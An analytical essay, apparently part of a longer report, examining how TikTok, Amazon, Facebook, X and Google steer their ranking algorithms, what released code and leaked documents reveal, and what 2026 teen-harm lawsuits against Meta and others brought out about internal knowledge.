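Heating boosts individual videos. TikTok is also accused of changing its main feed to show a category of people less often.

The accusation comes from a lawsuit that Kentucky's attorney general filed in October 2024, after 14 states had investigated TikTok for more than two years. Officials blacked out the passages that drew on TikTok's internal documents, but so poorly that Kentucky Public Radio recovered about 30 pages by copying and pasting the text. A judge then sealed the whole complaint, but NPR's reporters had already read the passages, and *States probed TikTok for years* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024) describes them.

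An internal report found "a high volume of … not attractive subjects" in the For You feed, TikTok's main list of videos. According to the complaint, TikTok then changed its algorithm to show fewer of them, and this change promoted "a narrow beauty norm" and could harm young users. TikTok's spokesman, Alex Haurek, replied that the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes and takes outdated documents out of context". He also called it irresponsible to publish sealed material. He does not deny the change in the quoted parts of his statement.

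ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform* rightly presents this as Kentucky's allegation. The public has a few words from TikTok's report, with a gap in the middle, and the state's summary of what the company did next. The public doesn't know who ordered the change, how the software classified someone as unattractive, or how many fewer such videos people saw afterwards.

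If the complaint is accurate, TikTok saw a pattern in its feed that nobody had chosen, disliked it, and changed the ranking to reduce it. The unchosen pattern fits the loss-of-control reading, while the company's ability to change it fits the owner-control reading. The precision of that control would depend on the classifier. A model that rates appearance will make mistakes, probably unevenly across ages and skin colours, so TikTok may have demoted many people its staff would not have picked. An A/B test from the launch would show how large the change was and who lost views.

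### Amazon's product search

Amazon's search ranks its own products alongside those of other companies. In September 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing people who had worked on the project, that Amazon had changed its search in late 2018 to favour products that made it more money. The search team had resisted this for years, and Amazon's lawyers had rejected a plan to put profit directly into the ranking formula.

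According to the Journal, Amazon made profit one of the measures by which engineers judged changes to its search, rather than adding it to the ranking formula. Suppose a team tests a change that gives extra points to products that arrive the next day. If Amazon's own batteries arrive quickly and earn it more per sale, they move up the list, the profit measure rises, and the team launches the change. The new formula then favors the more profitable batteries through delivery speed, although profit is still not part of it.

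Amazon answered that it had not changed its ranking criteria to include profitability. That could be entirely true of the formula, but the Journal's claim concerned the success metric, and a firm can change its ranking substantially by choosing which changes to keep after testing. This form of control is gradual and fairly subtle, because each new term can also be good for shoppers, and an outsider reading the formula would find nothing wrong with it. It is also imprecise, since executives who add profit to the metric don't choose which products will rise.

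In a second report, from October 2021, Reuters described internal documents from Amazon's business in India. These indicated that staff had intervened much more directly, using a technique called "search seeding" to place newly launched own-brand products among the first two or three results. This resembles TikTok's heating, except that the target was a position in the list rather than a number of views. Amazon said it believed the claims were "factually incorrect and unsubstantiated", and that it could not confirm the documents because Reuters had not shared them.

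Outside audits can't easily decide who is right. Dash, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Antitrust, Amazon, and Algorithmic Auditing*, examined four other parts of Amazon's shop, including the offer it selects by default when several sellers stock the same product. They explain why even a clear pattern in Amazon's favour wouldn't prove that the company intended it. Shoppers may prefer Amazon's products, and a fair ranking would then put those products high. Auditors often have no neutral version of the shop to compare with, and shoppers' preferences partly depend on what Amazon has been showing them.

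Documents are therefore more useful here than measurements. For the 2019 report, the most useful would be the launch reports for the new terms in Amazon's search ranking. If they show that Amazon made changes because profit rose, even though sales or customer satisfaction fell, then it was steering its search for its own gain. If every term that passed the test also did well on the older measures, profit may have made little difference to what shoppers saw.

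### Facebook's emergency settings in 2020

Facebook's emergency measures around the 2020 election are among the clearest examples of a chief executive ordering a ranking result, though unlike in the other cases, the company was trying to limit harm. The New York Times reported in November 2020 that, in the days after the vote, staff showed Mark Zuckerberg how fast false claims about it were spreading, and he agreed to give much more weight to an internal score for the quality of news publishers.

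According to the Times, people then saw more from large outlets such as CNN and the Times itself, and less from highly partisan sites. The newspaper had gained readers from the change it was reporting on, and it relied on people who knew of the decision. But its account is consistent with Meta's own data, in which Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24%.

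Facebook's "break-glass" measures were settings that staff expected to reduce the spread of election rumours. Because the settings were ready, engineers changed the ranking for everyone without designing anything new. No document shows that staff understood the spread of these rumours better in November than in October.

The settings were imprecise. A publisher score applies to everything a publisher puts out, so it raises a careless story from a good newspaper and lowers an accurate one from a bad site. Many of the 63 emergency changes were presumably also in effect at once, which would make it hard even for Facebook's own analysts to tell what each one had done.

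Facebook later withdrew most of the measures. Frances Haugen said on television in October 2021 that it did so because it put growth ahead of safety. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of integrity, had told the Times that the company never planned to keep them. Nick Clegg replied to Haugen that the measures had also held back a lot of harmless material, and that Facebook had made some of them permanent, including the one that stopped recommending political groups.

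Clegg's reason is convincing for the crudest measures, but less so for the publisher score, which Facebook already used at a lower weight in normal times and could have left at an intermediate one. Zuckerberg had also weighed safety measures against engagement before, refusing a wider limit on reshares in April 2020 if it would reduce MSI by much. The amount of engagement he was willing to risk probably changed in November, since Facebook's engineers had been able to adjust weights all along.

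When Facebook switched the measures off, it could have tested Clegg's explanation against Haugen's by leaving each measure on for a random 1% of users. After a few months, it would have known how much harmless material each measure held back, how much misinformation it stopped, and how often people opened the app with it on. If Facebook ran such tests, the results would show whether it dropped the measures that held back the most harmless material or the ones that reduced visits the most.

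## What released source code and leaked technical manuals show

On 31 March 2023, about six weeks after its engineers had multiplied the ranking scores of Elon Musk's posts by 1,000, Twitter published much of the source code behind its feed. Musk said this would let any interested person determine "with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". Bekavac and Mayer audited the September 2025 version of the code. They worked backwards from the finished feed, tracing each decision to whatever had produced it, and sorted the parts of the system into four groups by how much an outsider can learn about them.

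| What the public code contains | Example | What a reader can learn |
|---|---|---|
| A rule and its numbers | X drops posts more than 48 hours old | Exactly what the rule does |
| A rule whose live numbers X keeps elsewhere | A cut in the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow | What the rule does, but not how strongly |
| A request to an outside model | Labels that Grok, X's language model, attaches to posts | Which labels exist, but not how a post earns one |
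| Only a name | A list of "evergreen" posts | That the list exists |

The code X released did not show the decisions that matter most for ranking. X had not released the code for the servers that run its post-scoring models, and the public formula gave all 30 weights a placeholder value of zero.

Firms have some good reasons for leaving parts of their ranking systems out of the code they release. A trained model can reveal what individual users did, and spammers can evade a filter more easily once they have read it. Weights are often missing because engineers change them too often to keep them in the code. But the omissions are serious, because the data usually shape a ranking more than the code does. The Knight First Amendment Institute points out that two models trained on the same data by different methods will generally behave more alike than two models trained by the same method on different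 data.

### The weights Twitter published in 2023

Twitter withheld its training data and trained models, citing safety and privacy in an announcement quoted in *Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm* (2023). It did publish the weights it gave to different kinds of engagement, in a file separate from the main code. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* lists 0.5 points for a like, 13.5 for a reply, and 75 for a reply that the tweet's author then responded to. Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist who found the file, thought the formula was very similar to Facebook's MSI, according to NYU CSMaP.

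The released file, which dates from 2023, gives a reply 27 times the weight of a like. That weighting is a plausible cause of the political tilt that Twitter measured in 2020 and never explained, but the file doesn't show what the weights were in 2020.

One reaction collected in *Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm* also got the weights wrong. It said that the code multiplied likes by 30, retweets by 20 and replies by 1, and advised people to seek likes. The published formula weights them in the opposite order. The numbers probably came from another part of the system, since pashanomics, in *Twitter Algorithm Review*, noticed that a like's value relative to a reply seemed to differ between the quick early ranking model and the main one. Even hand-written code that anyone can inspect can therefore mislead people who read only one part of it.

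Twitter's released code confirmed that its ranking system favoured paying customers. The system multiplied the scores of accounts with a paid blue checkmark by 4 for users who followed them and by 2 for everyone else. Only Twitter could have known how much this changed those accounts' reach, and it would have needed an A/B test to find out.

### Labels for Musk and the parties

A set of labels in the code, including "author_is_elon", "author_is_republican" and "author_is_democrat", attracted the most attention. The code didn't show how the company used them, as Fortune (2023) reported, but many people took them as proof that Twitter ranked these groups differently. Twitter's engineers said on the day of the release that staff used the labels only for statistics, to check whether a change helped or hurt one group. Musk said he hadn't known about the labels, and the company removed them.

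The engineers' explanation is plausible, because a firm that wants to avoid favouring one party has to measure how each party is doing. But it would not rule out favouritism, because Twitter could also have used the statistics to decide which changes to keep, as Amazon reportedly used profit. If managers rejected a new weight that raised replies by 1% because it cut Musk's views by 5%, and often made similar decisions, the system would come to favour him. No published record shows that Twitter did this, but its engineers had a strong reason to watch Musk's numbers, because they had just seen him fire a colleague who told him that public interest in him was falling.

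The 2025 code contained a similar label. Grok could mark a post as politically left, right or neutral, and according to a comment beside the label, it was only for metrics and did not affect recommendations. Consistent with that comment, Bekavac and Mayer found no filter, score adjustment or model input in the released code that uses the label, but they couldn't rule out that some unreleased service does. The code could also record how many left, right and neutral posts each user received, although the setting for that was off by default. If X switched it on, the company would have the data it needed to find a political tilt.

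### From a written boost to a learned one

By September 2025, X had removed its explicit boosts for paid checkmarks. It instead gave the ranking model the author's checkmark status as an input, and the model learned from users' behaviour how to use it.

Suppose a local newspaper has bought a checkmark, and one of its articles is being ranked for Ruth, who doesn't follow the paper. In the 2023 code, an engineer could see the number 2 and know that the checkmark had doubled the article's score. In the later system, the checkmark might raise the predicted chance that Ruth will comment from 5% to 6% and lower the prediction for her friend Tom, but neither effect is written in the code.

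X's staff can still measure such effects by running the model twice on the same post, once with the checkmark and once without, and comparing the scores. Bekavac and Mayer suggest that researchers ask X for this test. Over a few million posts, it would give a good estimate of the average advantage of paying, but it would not explain that advantage, and the result could change the next time X trains the model. Now that the model learns the effect, staff can no longer look up the boost, and outsiders have lost nearly everything they knew about it.

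Staff also keep the ability to put a fixed boost back. It would be one more multiplication after the model has done its work.

### How much of X's ranking people still set

In January 2026 X published the code for a rewritten ranking system. Musk had promised the release a week earlier, along with monthly updates and notes explaining them, PPC Land reported. He also said the feed had been "purely AI" since November, according to Social Media Today. In the May version of its documentation, X (2026) says it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". A hand-engineered feature is a model input designed by engineers, such as the reputation score from 0 to 100 that the old system gave each account. The new model relies mainly on a record of what the user has liked, replied to and shared.

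The same document still describes a weighted sum, followed by a reduction for authors who appear repeatedly and an adjustment for posts from strangers. People therefore still chose how much weight each prediction got, but the document didn't give the weights.

X released those on 13 August 2026, in an update that made the public code 10 to 15 times larger, according to the TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted reading of the code, lists these weights among others:

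| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Reply | 5 |
| Reply to an original post, when user and author follow each other | 20 |
| Copying the post's link | 20 |
| Each second spent looking at the post | 0.004 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

X makes five more adjustments after computing the sum. The second post from the same author keeps 62.5% of its score and the third keeps 43.75%. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75%, as do replies and reposts from accounts the user follows. Another adjustment lifts a post from a small account to around fifteenth place in the feed so that people see it. "Purely AI" is a fair description of how X now predicts what a user will do, but the order of the feed also depends on dozens of numbers that staff chose.

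The weights X published apply to predictions of what a user will do, not to reports already made. X added a long comment to the code to explain this because people had begun to misread the weights as meaning that one report cancels out 468 likes (234 ÷ 0.5). If Ruth has a 10% chance of liking a post and a 0.01% chance of reporting it, the predicted like adds 0.05 points to the post's score and the predicted report subtracts about 0.023. Reports are so rare that they would barely affect the score without a very large weight.

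X's updates since August also give outsiders something they never had for Facebook, a dated record of staff adjusting a live formula. Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, tracked the weight for marking a post "not interested":

| Date in 2026 | Weight of "not interested" |
|---|---|
| August | −43.2 |
| Late September | −47.52 |
| Mid-October | −52.272 |
| Early November | −53.07 |
| Shortly after 24 November | −55.72 |

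The first two changes are increases of exactly 10%, and the last is an increase of 5%. Such round steps suggest that someone raised the number, looked at the results and raised it again, although an automatic search could also move in fixed steps. Either way, X doesn't seem to have calculated the right value in advance. Although the penalty grew by 29%, it fell from 86.4 to 78.7 when measured in likes, because the weight of a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708 over the same months.

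In November X also acted against posts that fish for replies, which a formula that gives up to 20 points for a reply would be expected to encourage. A second model, Grok, labels such posts, and according to X's description of the label, predicted replies then no longer count towards the post's rank. Staff could write this rule without finding out why the ranking model rated the posts highly. The fix depends on how well Grok judges what counts as fishing, and Mick couldn't confirm that it was live because the last switch that controls it isn't in the public code.

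*What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the August code, notes that X also withheld the live model's trained weights and the instructions it gives Grok, and redacted several cut-offs in its safety rules. Outsiders also can't confirm that X runs the code it publishes. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reported that Musk promised in July 2026 to invite third parties to check this. Such a check would be more useful than another code release, provided the reviewers could see the live settings for individual accounts.

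### Google's leak and the trial exhibits

Google has never published its ranking code, but in March 2024 it accidentally published documentation for an internal search interface on the code-sharing site GitHub. Rand Fishkin, a marketing entrepreneur, and Mike King, a search consultant, wrote about it in May. King counted 14,014 attributes, which are named pieces of information that Google's systems can store about pages, sites and searches. Several were about clicks, including "goodClicks", "badClicks" and "lastLongestClicks".

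Google staff had long played down the role of clicks. In 2019 Gary Illyes, an analyst on the search team, wrote in an online question session that theories about click rates and time spent on a page were "generally made up crap". After the leak, Google confirmed that the documents were genuine but warned against assumptions based on "out-of-context, outdated, or incomplete information". The warning was reasonable up to a point, because the documentation contains no weights and a system can store an attribute without using it in ranking, just as Twitter's code could label someone a Republican without promoting or demoting them.

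Sworn testimony had already established that Google uses clicks to rank search results. At the US government's antitrust trial over Google's search business in October 2023, Pandu Nayak, a Google vice president in charge of search ranking, described a system called Navboost that draws on 13 months of users' clicks. Suppose people who search for a town's parking charges usually return from the first result within seconds, then open the third and stay there. Navboost can learn to move the third result up for that search without analyzing the text of either page.

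One slide in a 2016 presentation to Google's search staff, which became a trial exhibit, read, "We do not understand documents. We fake it." According to the presentation, Google watched how people reacted to a document and recorded their reactions. The government had a reason to choose this slide, because it was arguing that Google's huge store of click data kept rivals out. The line also comes from a talk and predates the language models that Google has since added to search. But the speaker is unlikely to have invented the basic claim, because the engineers in the audience knew how the system worked.

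The slide is weaker evidence of lost control than it sounds. It says that the software could not interpret the meaning of a page. Engineers could still know that clicks had moved a result up, and could reduce the influence of clicks. But they couldn't tell from the clicks whether people stayed on a page because it was accurate or because it told them what they wanted to hear.

Later evidence from the same case suggests that Google deliberately kept its ranking system easy for engineers to inspect. A court exhibit summarising a February 2025 call with HJ Kim, a Google engineer, records that people had designed the great majority of Google's ranking signals by hand so that engineers would know what to fix when something broke. Kim thought this gave Google an advantage over Microsoft, which relied on machine learning and so found faults harder to trace. Nayak had testified that handing all ranking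 to one deep-learning system would be risky because it would be very hard to control. Both men were praising their own employer's design, but even with Google's resources, its engineers saw this loss of control as a real danger and gave up some use of machine learning to avoid it.

### Which design is easier to control

Google's engineers are better placed than X's staff to explain a ranking. When a page ranks too high, they can look for the signal responsible. X's staff can trace a post's rank back to a prediction, such as a 6% chance of a reply, but the calculation behind that figure is spread across the model's internal numbers. Under X's old design, they could at least have looked at the reputation score and the other inputs.

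A hand-built system is only readable while people keep it tidy. The 2025 version of Twitter's old code ran to roughly 615,000 lines. It still contained parts of the 2023 system that no longer ran, with 36 references to settings that no longer existed. Bekavac and Mayer say they would have mistaken these parts for live ones if they hadn't checked how the code was connected. Facebook's runaway scores probably came from several boosts that each made sense alone. Replacing hundreds of features with one model leaves fewer chances for that kind of accident, and X says the change has greatly simplified its data systems.

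Engineers have poor foresight under both designs because they cannot calculate how users and publishers will respond. A learned system can also surprise them because retraining can change the ranking even when nobody has changed a setting. The reminder videos that kept Chinese users up at night may have worked this way.

The main difference between correcting a hand-written rule and correcting a learned model is precision. Engineers can change a rule that causes harm, but if a model has learned something harmful, they can either retrain it and risk changing other predictions, or add a filter or a penalty, as X did with posts that solicit replies. This second approach is quick and often works, but it leaves the model unchanged, so the harm can return in any post that the filter misses.

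A ranking system's design hardly affects whether a firm can direct it to a chosen result. Multiplying a post's score by 1,000 puts the post at the top whether a hand-written formula or a neural network produced the score.

### What the code settles about owners

The releases confirm that people at these companies choose what ranking rewards and can change it within weeks, and that Twitter sold reach along with its checkmark. Staff at X adjusted one number in its ranking system four times in about four months, which is evidence against the claim that ranking there has become a single system they can no longer adjust.

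The documents also refute some of the companies' own statements. Musk promised that readers could work out what users would see, but they couldn't, because the 2023 release left out the models that decide it. Nayak's testimony disproves Illyes's dismissal of clicks. Google had a legitimate worry that people would fake clicks if it confirmed using them, but that would justify saying nothing, not dismissing clicks as Illyes did.

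The code is much less helpful on political favouritism. Neither the 2023 party labels nor Grok's 2025 political label raised or lowered a score in any code that outsiders have seen. That counts against the crudest accusation, that a rule promotes Republicans. Favouritism could still come from the weight on replies, what the model has learned, or unpublished launch decisions.

It is also unclear whether X gave Musk special treatment after February 2023, partly because of the timing of the releases. X made only two substantive updates to its first public repository, in July 2023 and September 2025, and view counts on Musk's posts jumped between them, in July 2024. The dated record of weights that might have shown an adjustment does not begin until August 2026.

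## What court cases have brought out about knowledge inside the firms

X's published code shows how much weight a reply gets, but not what X's staff knew about the effects of that weight. Lawsuits over harm to young users have produced more evidence about companies' knowledge, because the outcome of a case often depends on what the company knew or should have known, and whether it could have acted.

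Both sides in a lawsuit have to hand over documents, so Meta's lawyers can answer a damaging memo by showing the jury the reply to it. Witnesses testify under oath and face questions from both sides. But companies can withhold legal advice they received, and a settlement can end a trial before all the evidence is heard. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg had not yet testified in a federal trial in Oakland, California, when Meta settled.

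### Where the cases stand

Thousands of lawsuits accuse Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube of designing their apps to hook children. Courts try a few first as test cases, and the results can influence how the two sides resolve the rest. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial* (2026) describes most of the outcomes through October, and most of the test cases ended without a verdict.

| Case | Outcome by early December 2026 |
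|---|---|
| Los Angeles, first trial (Meta and YouTube) | Jury found negligence on 25 March and awarded $6 million; both companies appealed |
| Los Angeles, second trial (two teenagers) | All four companies settled, Snap last, on 2 November |
| Federal court in California, states against Meta | Settled on 26 August, during the trial |
| Federal court in California, first school district | Settled with all the companies |
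| New Mexico, child safety (Meta) | Verdict against Meta on 24 March |
| Tennessee (Meta) | Settled in August, during the trial |

Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reported that the two March verdicts came a day apart. In June the Los Angeles judge refused to overturn that court's first verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026) and KFBK News Radio's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026) reported the appeals that followed in July.

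In the Oakland case, 29 states sued Meta together in 2023, and California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey went to trial first, in August 2026. About a week later, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle with 47 states. (Claims Journal later put the total at up to $18 billion, for nearly every state and territory.) *Internal Meta documents were at the center of Tennessee's historic social media* (Hall, 2026) reports that Tennessee's own trial ended the same week. *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (Reuters, 2026) describes the deal that ended the second Los Angeles trial. New Mexico's $25 billion penalty came from a separate case over Meta's data handling.

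### What a verdict decides

A finding of negligence means that a company failed to take reasonable care. A company can be negligent if it accepts a known harm for the sake of profit, or if it runs a system without finding out about a danger it should have known of. The Los Angeles verdict is therefore compatible with both readings of the internal documents.

The verdict also doesn't separate ranking from the rest of the app. Plaintiffs in these cases blame features such as autoplay and infinite scroll, partly because a 1996 law gives platforms broad immunity from claims over what users post (Carrier Management, 2023). That makes it safer to attack the design of the app than the choice of posts. In August 2026 an appeals court dismissed Meta's attempt to use that law against the states, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Celebrates Yet Another Court Order*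 (2026). A company that could have switched off autoplay may still have been unable to stop a ranking model from learning that a particular teenager lingers on posts about dieting.

New Mexico accused Meta of misleading the public about teenagers' safety. The verdict in that case, like the later one on data handling, concerns the company's statements rather than how well it understood its systems. Settlements decide even less. The documents and testimony are therefore more useful than the outcomes for judging what firms understood and controlled.

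### Research on compulsive use

In the autumn of 2018, Facebook researchers proposed a public audit of features that might lead to compulsive use, including autoplay, notifications about likes, and the endlessly scrolling feed. They suspected that such features "promote frequent, automatic, undesired behaviors" and wanted to identify and change the ones responsible. Duffy describes the proposal, which became public through the federal litigation, in *Facebook researchers previously proposed studying whether features were 'addictive,' documents show*.

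These features affect how many ranked posts a person sees, although they don't rank posts themselves. The ranking models then train on the resulting behaviour, including scrolling that the person would rather not have done.

Facebook never carried out the audit. Employees had worried that Tristan Harris, a former Google ethicist and one of the experts they were considering, might suggest changes that product teams wouldn't make. Another document listed lower engagement as a possible trade-off. Plaintiffs blame some of the same features for addiction, so the proposal helps them argue that the company saw the danger years ago. Meta spokeswoman Liza Crenshaw said the company had done other research on the subject, which led to parental controls and safer default settings for teenagers.

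Some of that research is public, including a survey of 20,000 users that Facebook released in May 2019. About 3% of the US users surveyed had "problematic use", meaning that they felt a lack of control over their use and had trouble with sleep, work or relationships because of it. The problem was most common among teenagers and young adults. The survey is good evidence against the charge that the company avoided the subject altogether, but a survey of this kind measures how many people are affected and doesn't identify which features affected them, as the audit was supposed to do.

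Facebook could have tested that by switching autoplay off for a random 1% of users and asking them and a comparison group how much control they felt. The quoted documents don't give the reason for dropping the audit. Fear of what the audit would recommend is a plausible explanation, but the only direct support for it is the worry about Harris.

Other exhibits concern teenagers. Tech Oversight (2026), a group that campaigns against the large technology companies, lists slides from 2019 that include the line "Teens can't switch off from Instagram even if they want to," and a 2018 report that found young users stay with the company longest. In Los Angeles, the plaintiff's lawyer used research on how long young users stay to argue that teenagers are valuable in the long term. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had testified that the app makes less money from teenagers than from any other age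 group, Fortune (2026) reported. Both claims can be true, because a 13-year-old who rarely clicks on advertisements may click on them for decades as an adult.

Meta's witnesses distinguished problematic use from addiction. A safety executive told the Tennessee jury that she could not "rule out" addiction to Instagram but had seen no evidence of anything beyond problematic use, according to Law360's *Meta Exec Can't 'Rule Out' Addiction But Doubts It, Jury Told*. The distinction matters in medicine, but it has little bearing on whether Meta knew that some teenagers wanted to stop scrolling and couldn't. The 2019 slides are evidence that Meta's researchers had heard this from teenagers, but much weaker evidence that anyone knew the cause.

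The most quoted exhibit is a chat in which researchers called Instagram a drug and themselves "basically pushers". Meta says plaintiffs' lawyers use "cherry-picked quotes" to mislead. That objection is fair for a chat message, which may have been a joke, but not for a finished study.

The evidence about the other companies is thinner, partly because they have settled so many of the test cases. Katzenberger's *'We're basically pushers'* describes a 5,807-page filing in which four experts review the companies' internal material. An earlier filing, which Carrier Management reported in 2023, cites documents from TikTok's parent, ByteDance. The plaintiffs say these show the company knew that young people are easier to lure into dangerous stunts they see on the app, because their ability to judge risk is still developing. The social media companies relied on the 1996 law in their defence. If the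 plaintiffs' summary is accurate, TikTok could have foreseen the harm, and the obvious correction would have been to demote such videos for young users. A dated record of demotions would show whether TikTok did this.

### The study that Meta stopped

A firm chooses ignorance when it avoids, stops or hides work that would have informed it. Plaintiffs say this happened with Project Mercury, a 2020 study in which Meta's scientists and the survey firm Nielsen looked at what happened when people gave up Facebook.

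People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to documents quoted in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). The school districts' filing says Meta then called off further work and decided internally that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the result. Meta says it halted a flawed pilot, according to Particle.news' *Unredacted Filings Allege Meta Shelved Study Showing Mental Health Gains*.

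The worry about news coverage was scientifically reasonable. People who give up Facebook know they have done so, and those who have read that it makes users unhappy may expect to feel better and then say they do. But a flawed pilot is usually a reason to run a better study. Meta was far better placed than any university to do this, and could have compared people who had seen a lot of the coverage with people who had seen little, or relied on measures other than self-reports.

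Even a perfect version of Project Mercury would have revealed little about ranking, because giving up Facebook removes the feed, messages, groups and notifications together. A study of ranking would have to leave people on Facebook and change only the order of the posts they saw, as the election experiment did that year. That experiment focused on politics, but asking teenagers about sleep and mood in a similar one would have come much closer to answering the plaintiffs' questions.

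### A safety setting that cost too much

Instagram's "Take a Break" feature suggests that users pause after scrolling for a set time. The dispute over it shows what kind of change executives could make and how they decided, although the feature doesn't rank anything.

George Volichenko, a data scientist on Instagram's mental well-being team in 2022 and 2023, told the Oakland jury that his team had wanted to turn the feature on automatically for younger teenagers, but managers refused. "The tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable," he testified (Ortutay, 2026, *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief's frustration over safety feature*). Those metrics were how long and how often people used Meta's products. Zuckerberg had reasoned similarly in 2020, when he said he would not remove the downstream term more widely if doing so reduced MSI too much.

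Few teenagers chose to turn on the feature, so it is unlikely to have had much effect. An internal document put use among teenagers at 1.8%, according to Michigan Public's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026). In a blog post when the feature came out, Mosseri wrote that more than 90% of its users kept it on. At 1.8% use, that would be about 1.6% of all teenagers. He agreed in court that Meta had never disclosed the 1.8% figure.

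Mosseri called the low rate "entirely moot" because Meta made the feature a default for teenagers in late 2024. The states' lawyer replied that Meta did so after the states had sued. In the August 2026 settlement, Meta went further and agreed to a hard cap on children's daily time. Meta could therefore have made this kind of correction all along, but it had not been willing to accept the drawbacks.

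Mosseri had told the Los Angeles jury that it was "really hard to imagine" a case in which putting safety first wasn't good for revenue. The Instagram executive responsible for the algorithm gave similar evidence in Tennessee, according to Law360's *Instagram Algorithm Czar Tells Jury Safety Helps Profits*. Volichenko's account seems to describe such a case, at least in the short run. Mosseri could still be right about the long run, since Facebook's own two-year holdout found that people with fewer quality terms in their ranking ended up less active. If he is, the managers were relying on a misleading measure of their own interests when they turned down safety changes.

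It is also unclear which measure they were protecting. Instagram's top data scientist told the Tennessee jury that the goal is more "sessions" by teenagers, not more time, though he admitted that time has been rising (Law360's *Instagram Wants Teen 'Sessions,' Not Time, Tenn. Jury Told*). A teenager who puts the phone down for ten minutes and comes back might add a session. If Instagram judged the default by sessions alone, it is hard to see why the loss was so large. Either time counted for more than the data scientist said, or Instagram had changed its goal since Volichenko's day, or many teenagers who took a break didn't come back that evening. The test results the managers saw would show which explanation is right.

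### The figures a lawyer removed

In July 2023, Instagram's designers and others prepared a presentation on teenagers' safety for Mosseri and other leaders. According to Engadget's *Adam Mosseri says it's 'news to me'*, the presentation showed that posts about suicide, self-injury and eating disorders had a disproportionately large teenage audience, two and a half times that among adults. It also showed that teenagers viewed posts Instagram classed as "non-recommendable" to them at 1.5 times the adult rate.

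A company lawyer then told staff to remove those figures to "limit" Mosseri's "exposure to this information", according to messages that the states showed the jury in August 2026. Daily Journal's *Instagram chief pressed on efforts to limit 'exposure' to teen safety concerns* (2026) reports that the messages also mention "litigation risk" and avoiding "more facebook files". Haugen's leak may therefore have made Meta's staff less willing to show such findings to their own leaders.

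Mosseri testified that the instruction was "news to me" and that he had never discussed limiting what he saw. He said he understood that lawyers check whether documents are accurate and make sense. The messages don't fit that explanation well, because the reason given in them is exposure, not a mistake in the figures.

Francesco Fogu, Instagram's director of product design, said he was surprised because nobody had told him to "hide data from leadership" before. He said the lawyers eventually let him give the figures to Instagram's leaders aloud, and the slides still linked to the reports containing them. Under questioning from Meta's lawyer, he said the presentation had been the "catalyst" for Instagram's restricted accounts for teenagers.

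Fogu's testimony shows what a trial can add to a leak. Given that testimony, it is quite possible that the leaders heard the figures despite the lawyer's edit, and that the edit mainly kept them out of a document that might later reach a court. Someone who had only the messages would conclude that the lawyer had kept Mosseri from learning the figures. If the leaders didn't hear them, people working for Mosseri chose to keep him from knowing.

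The figures don't show whether Instagram's ranking was responsible. Suppose posts that Instagram shouldn't recommend to teenagers made up 2 of every 1,000 posts that adults viewed and 3 of every 1,000 that teenagers viewed. The rule against recommending such posts was working if most of the ones teenagers saw came from accounts they already followed, but failing if most came from recommendations. A breakdown by where in the app people saw the posts would settle this, and Instagram could presumably produce one from its viewing records.

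The larger audience for posts about self-harm could have arisen without anyone intending it. Some teenagers look for such posts, and a model that learns from their behaviour will recommend more to them. Instagram could measure how much the model contributes by leaving those posts out of recommendations for a random group of teenagers and counting how many such posts they still saw.

Meta's other figures on harmful posts come from surveys. In one, 8.4% of young teenagers said they had seen someone harm themselves or threaten to on Instagram in the previous week, according to Particle.news' *Unsealed deposition says 1 in 5 young teens report unwanted sexual images*. Mosseri called such surveys "notoriously problematic", and people do misremember what they saw and when. The figures in the 2023 presentation appear to be counts of views, which would avoid that problem and make the lawyer's decision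 to remove them more serious.

### What lawyers and executives did to research

The 2023 presentation wasn't the only case of its kind. In October 2025 Yvonne Williams, a judge in Washington, D.C., found that Meta's lawyers had told researchers to "remove", "block", "button up" and "limit" their research to reduce the company's liability (Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health*). Courts normally keep legal advice secret, but Williams applied an exception for advice that a client uses to commit a crime or fraud, having found probable cause to think it fit.

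Meta disagreed, saying that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed" (Engadget, *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*). In July 2026 an appeals court let the ruling stand because the court found no clear and indisputable error in it, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business group that had asked for the ruling to be reversed.

Federal judges in California took a different view of the exception. *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row* (Field, 2026) reports that one judge refused in January 2026 to apply it to documents about Meta's research on young users. In May a magistrate judge also refused, in a dispute over lawyers who had urged changes to a slide deck, though he ordered Meta to hand over more versions of the deck (Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL*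 (2026)). The courts disagree about whether the advice was part of a fraud, but not about whether Meta's lawyers asked for changes, which is what matters for judging how information moved inside the company.

Meta has also said that its lawyers never edit results and could not approve or reject research projects. Senators put this denial to a former Meta researcher, Sattizahn (2025), who had told them otherwise. The denial about results may be literally true, because removing a figure from a slide doesn't alter the study that produced it, but people who could act on the finding may then never see it.

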